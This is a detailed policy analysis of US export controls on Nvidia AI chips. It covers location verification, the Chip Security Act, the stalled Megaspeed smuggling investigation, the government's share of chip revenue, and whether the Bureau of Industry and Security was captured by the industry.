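BIS could rely less on Nvidia by running some landmarks itself. Ten servers around South-East Asia would cost about $250,000 a year at the estimated price, or 0.2 per cent of the enforcement unit's budget for fiscal 2026. BIS would then have its own timings and its own record of which chips had stopped replying. It would still rely on Nvidia to say which keys belong to genuine chips, and on the sellers for a list of who bought each chip.

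### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification, Transformer reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

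The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The original bill allowed only 180 days. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only as far as is practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Rehman's paper is a blog post, and he claims no legal expertise.

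The bill allows facility inspections or company attestations as alternatives to location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them. Although supporters present the bill as chip tracking, the department could satisfy it by accepting companies' statements without proof from the chips, which would leave self-assessment largely as it is.

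Rehman's main complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without specifying random or short-notice visits. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The quoted wording does not stop Commerce from requiring random or short-notice visits.

The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, and would direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

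Supporters of the Chip Security Act sometimes overstate what it prohibits. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims that the text "explicitly forbids" backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes from the 2025 version only prevents the bill from being read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. A company could still choose to add either feature.

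The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott had approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, the last agreement its backers needed from congressional leaders. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the text had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. A year earlier, a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

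### Is it feasible?

The industry's main objection has been that the technology is unproven. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before any law was passed, and called the tracking requirements "burdensome". In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

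Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

Nvidia's own requirement of 30 November has since made it hard to claim that location verification is infeasible. The word "untested" is still partly justified, because nobody has published results from a global network that smugglers were trying to deceive, and the accuracy studies mostly used cooperative machines. CAIS Action Fund objects that no system could meet the trade groups' demand for proof at a global scale before global deployment. Starting with landmarks around Singapore and Malaysia would avoid this problem,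 because the distances there leave room for error and investigators already have suspects.

The trade groups also point out that many data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. The bill's other options, such as audits, avoid this obstacle but bring back the problems of access and cost that location signals were meant to solve.

Security researchers generally accept that the method has weaknesses but disagree that these make it useless. IAPS expects it to deter companies that fear being caught and to raise costs for those that don't. It compares the method to a spam filter, which misses sophisticated attacks but stops enough crude ones to be worth having. This is probably the right standard for chips. The network in Operation Gatekeeper changed labels and lied about customers, and nothing in the record suggests that it could have forged a signed reply, though a state laboratory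 might.

### Backdoors, in Washington and Beijing

Nvidia's strongest argument is that foreign customers may not trust chips that report their location and may buy from Huawei instead. Opponents of the bill have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that gave the American government a built-in way to read encrypted messages. The government abandoned it after protests.

CAIS Action Fund replies that location software would report a chip's position only to within about 50 miles and could not read the data the chip processes. The group says that under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect customers' privacy but leave the seller to judge what counts as credible. The group adds that tracking could increase exports, because Washington would have less reason to restrict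 sales to whole countries.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator published no proof that the chip contained one. Transformer linked the Chinese concerns to the American bill, and Nvidia responded with a statement denying backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

Washington was about to license some sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. To keep its Chinese customers, Nvidia had to show Beijing that its chips gave the US no hidden control, while members of Congress were demanding that it add a way to locate them.

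As the bill's supporters correctly say, reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it, but some advocates of location verification want to go further. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day throttle or lock chips found in forbidden places. The unsigned plan proposes that, once the system has proved accurate, chips that fail their checks should have their performance reduced. A Chinese buyer could therefore reasonably see location reporting as a first step toward such controls, even if the software does nothing else today.

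Nvidia argued in its defence that software the user controls is not a hardware backdoor. That was easier to argue while Fleet Intelligence was optional. A neocloud in Malaysia still installs the program itself, but Nvidia now requires this as a condition of doing business.

The conflict could return with licensed sales of the H200. The committee's text applies to covered chips that anyone exports, and the quoted passage makes no exception for licensed sales to China. If those chips had to prove they were still at the approved data centre, landmarks in Singapore would be much too far away to show which Chinese city a chip was in. Nvidia or BIS would need trusted servers inside China, where they would be under the authority of the regulator that summoned Nvidia.

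## How independent is the regulator from the companies?

Audit reports, location data and licence applications help only if BIS is free to act on them. That freedom is in doubt because BIS gets much of its information from the companies it regulates, and because the US government earns money when Nvidia sells certain chips to China. In the most detailed public case, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the officials investigating Megaspeed, and the investigation stalled a few months later.

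BIS had to ask Nvidia what Megaspeed had bought through server makers, and the inventory Nvidia supplied was about 50,000 chips short. Congress has had similar trouble. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reports that, according to former congressional staff who spoke to Semafor, Nvidia said in 2025 that it could not make its chips locatable without entirely new technology. One former staffer said a committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia told other offices. Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who was better placed than most members to press them, that they could do it.

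### Nvidia's contacts with BIS

The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce did not say in their joint statement when prosecutors took over the Megaspeed case. They mentioned Commerce's request for Nvidia's sales records, but not Nvidia's own approaches to BIS officials. The public knows about those approaches from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, though replies from the companies and officials support parts of their accounts.

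| Step in 2025 | Who reports it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records (May) | The government, on the record | None needed |
| Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, calls Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (late summer) | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Nvidia says Teter did not then know of Jensen Huang's affair |
| Teter emails BIS investigators (August) | Unnamed officials, to The New York Times | Commerce says Kessler did not order anyone to share information |
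| BIS staff must route Nvidia requests through Kessler | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | BIS says it enforces "strictly by the book" |
| The Justice Department asks BIS to pause (late 2025) | Unnamed people, to both | The Justice Department does not comment on continuing investigations |

According to Bloomberg's report in The Business Times, Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter, asked Kessler whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. BIS had not been involved. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, so it is unclear why Teter needed to know. Nvidia says it contacts officials to provide information, ask for guidance and help stop smuggling.

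In his email to the investigators, Teter asked for a meeting and wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. They declined and forwarded the exchange to Kessler, who told them hours later to keep handling the case by the book. Agents often talk to companies involved in a case, according to Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, which quotes The New York Times. But these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their own superior. They also had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*.

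Bloomberg's sources said that in the following weeks BIS staff needed Kessler's approval to approach Nvidia, a restriction that applied to no other company. Staff also had instructions not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary in external communications. Kessler already insisted on examining nearly every licence application himself, so the restriction may reflect how he ran the bureau, though that would not explain why he singled out Nvidia.

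### Did the contacts cause the pause?

The reports do not establish that Nvidia got the investigation stopped, as NDTV Profit points out, although the order of events suggests it. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Freedom Bunker, reported that some Justice Department officials worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia "had tainted the investigation". If that is why they took over, Teter's outreach contributed to the pause, but only because prosecutors wanted to protect the case from it.

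The handover may also have been routine, since BIS refers its criminal cases to the Justice Department. But BIS could have kept using its own administrative powers, such as restricting Megaspeed's access to American technology, while prosecutors worked on the case. Instead it paused, and $787 million worth of Nvidia's newest chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a much broader allegation from four unnamed people. They said Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick regularly obstructed investigations of foreign companies suspected of selling Nvidia chips to China. One counted "50 or 60" such investigations and said most stopped after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. The sources said investigators grew so frustrated that they began sending cases to the FBI, including the one against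 Super Micro's co-founder. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim that he interfered "completely false".

Two facts count against the strongest version of this account. First, BIS agents were detaining smuggled chips in Operation Gatekeeper in the spring of 2025, so not every case had stopped, although the buyer there was a shell company and not one of Nvidia's large customers. Second, CBS News' sources said that Commerce had gone 18 months without adding a company to the Entity List, but the Federal Register shows additions on 9 October 2025, about 13 months before Megaspeed's. The sources may still be right about what happened in meetings, but their word alone doesn't prove it.

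### What the government earns from chip sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales to China of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang had bargained him down. Neither Congress nor BIS wrote the arrangement into law. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had published no regulation requiring it, and that such a demand could expose the company to lawsuits.

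The deal faces serious legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The companies agreed to pay, which might make the payment voluntary, but that is hard to argue when the government expects the money in return for a licence. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected on policy grounds, arguing that the deal gave the government a reason to license technology that would help China's AI.

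The government found a firmer legal basis for taking a share of H200 sales. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a percentage of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. The government collects that share, 25 per cent, as an import tariff. Trump imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies when H200s enter the United States for testing.

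The Constitution bans taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports formally avoids the ban. Critics can reply that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since it exempts chips for American data centres and falls mainly on chips that are imported and then re-exported. Nvidia has the clearest right to test that argument in court, but suing would put its own export licences at risk.

If the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October 2026 were all H200s, and customs valued them at their sale price, the tariff came to $600 million. That is nearly twice the penalties BIS imposed in 2025 and about two and a half times its annual budget. But BIS doesn't keep the money, and the sum is less than 0.01 per cent of federal spending. The arrangement matters more as a precedent, because it attaches a payment to a security decision.

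### Who kept Megaspeed off the Entity List?

The most public evidence against Commerce came from another cabinet member, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 13 November 2026 he told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured listing Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. He also said that "Commerce has the pen", a remark also covered in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026).

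The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote. If the Treasury had a vote on Megaspeed, the departments Bessent named would have had three votes out of five. Without the Treasury, they would also have needed the vote of Energy, whose position is not public. But Commerce chairs the committee, and under the EAR the 30 days members have to vote start only when the chair circulates a proposal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President. No public record shows whether Commerce circulated a proposal on Megaspeed before November, or whether anyone appealed.

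Inquisitr relays a more dramatic version that unnamed sources gave Axios. They said White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick from the autumn of 2025, and that Bessent eventually asked him in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." Commerce says the conversation never happened, and Bessent refused to discuss it. Public Trust Tracker records that Trump said of Lutnick on 16 November, "He might have delayed it." A few days earlier, the White House had said the President had complete confidence in Lutnick.

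BIS listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent's interview. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. BIS therefore did not have to wait for proof. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that officials had suspected the company since 2024 and that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay.

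Megaspeed was one of several companies that Commerce left alone. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quoted a former employee who called the halt in listings "a complete stop", and reported that the last year-long gap was in 2008. Reuters reported in June that the government had also held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. CXMT makes its own chips, so a wish to protect Nvidia's sales would not explain its case. Axios' sources said Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China, which could explain every case.

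Other departments also took over some of BIS's rule-writing. BIS normally writes export rules itself, because it has the legal authority and the specialists. But BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council "wrote and directed" November's rule on remote access, MeriTalk reported. BIS issued that rule three days after the Treasury Secretary criticised its parent department on television. The administration as a whole could therefore still act against Nvidia's wishes, but only after a scandal had drawn in people senior to BIS.

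### The White House and Nvidia's board

The same administration then helped Jensen Huang get his job back. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the directors did not intend to reinstate him. Vice President JD Vance pressed Trump's case to the board over the following weekend, according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*, and Nvidia announced Huang's return on 23 November. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into the board meeting, which he neither confirmed nor denied, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*.

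Nvidia said it was confident, based on input from senior levels of the government, that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, notes that the company did not name the officials or say what information their assurances were based on.

Those officials spoke while their government was still investigating. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that Alice Huang worked for China. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the FBI was looking into such reports and that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Prosecutors have not charged her, China denies the allegation, and Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas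 about chip smuggling, some of them months ago. A person familiar with the matter said Nvidia is not a target. The White House assurances don't bind prosecutors, but a prosecutor who found evidence against Huang would now be contradicting the President.

Trump seems to have been motivated more by the economy than by the licence revenue. In CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), officials said that economic concerns drove his effort. Nvidia's shares opened 33 per cent higher on the day Huang returned, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value across some 24 billion shares. Huang also told House members about a $25 million donation from Nvidia to the White House ballroom project, though nobody has shown that Nvidia got a decision in return.

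### Who can check BIS?

Congress has the strongest powers and has begun to use them. After questioning Huang on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not attend a public hearing on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed the subpoena, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. Semafor had reported that the White House told Lutnick not to appear. The White House denied this, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*, and Lutnick then agreed to testify.

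House Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the Megaspeed case. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) covers the inquiry and separate scrutiny of Lutnick's family finances. As the minority, Democrats can request documents but cannot compel them until they take control of Congress in January 2027.

The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand the department's internal records without a vote in Congress. In its two 2026 audits, the office bluntly criticized BIS's end-use checks, and it has announced an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. On 2 December Representative Zoe Lofgren asked it to also investigate whether Lutnick told Kessler to intervene for Nvidia, and whether Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, influenced the department. House Science Committee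 Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) lists her questions, which are not findings. A senior official is performing the inspector general's duties, and a president can remove an inspector general, so investigating a cabinet member would test the office's independence much more than auditing missing paperwork did.

Courts can do little about a regulator that fails to act. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. So nobody could have sued to make the government put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Courts have a larger role once prosecutors bring charges, because the government must show its evidence at trial.

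Journalists have found much of what is public about the contacts, and they also found the gap in Nvidia's count. They cannot compel anyone to hand over emails, so readers have to weigh the accounts of unnamed officials, some of whom may have quarrels with Lutnick, against official denials.

### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the industry instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count a shift away from the public interest as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and results from the industry's intent and action. By this definition, a regulator is not captured if it is merely weak or shares a company's opinions for its own reasons.

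Nvidia has clearly tried to influence the regulator's decisions. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Teter told more than a dozen officials working on the H200's licence terms that he was in a meeting with Trump, who "wants this to go fast". He called a requirement to know cloud customers before shipping a deal-killer. Nvidia also wanted to raise the threshold for vetting buyers from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands. BIS replied that it routinely discusses conditions with companies and that four departments approve the final versions. The rule BIS published that month still required applicants to list certain remote users, so Nvidia did not get everything it wanted.

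The government's decisions have not consistently favoured Nvidia. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, licensed the H20 that August and opened the way for the H200 in January 2026, all of which Nvidia wanted. But it also restricted the H20 in April 2025 and limited remote access in November 2026 over Nvidia's objections. The H20 restriction shows that access can be misleading evidence of influence. On 9 April 2025, KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported that the White House had shelved the restriction after Huang attended a dinner costing $1 million a head. The same day, by Nvidia's account, the government told the company that it needed a licence.

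Other explanations cover part of the record:

- **Scarce staff:** BIS had lost a fifth of its workforce, which helps to explain slow licences and missed site visits. One person told NPR that it also delayed the H20 restriction. But it took BIS only ten days to list Megaspeed once Bessent complained in public, and a staff shortage is no reason to restrict contact with a single company.
- **Deference to prosecutors:** Agencies often hold back so as not to alert suspects or expose evidence. This is a good explanation for the pause in BIS's own inquiry. It is a weaker one for the missing listing, because the press had revealed the investigation by October 2025, and BIS eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal case was still open.
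- **A sincere policy:** BIS says it is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology", a statement quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Officials who believe this would license H200s and resist new rules without any prompting from Nvidia, though Huang had lobbied Trump for the same policy. It does not require selling to a company that other departments suspect of diversion.

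The fear of a new trade war explains the freeze on listings better than any of these, but it rests on Axios' unnamed sources.

Regulatory capture is also hard to measure when the government contradicts itself about the public interest. Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the A100. Inquisitr reported the limit as the H100. But since January the administration had allowed sales to China of the H200, which is better than both.

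The evidence supports a narrower charge than regulatory capture. BIS is independent in the sense that Nvidia neither controls nor pays it. But independent oversight also requires the power to act on findings, and BIS did not use that power on Megaspeed until the cabinet was arguing about the case on television. Influence also ran both ways, since a company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to need the President's help to settle who should run it.

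The explanations would be easier to tell apart if we knew when Kessler first told staff to route Nvidia requests through him and when the Justice Department asked for the pause. If Kessler gave that instruction before Teter's call, there is little reason to think Nvidia prompted it. BIS's records should contain both dates.
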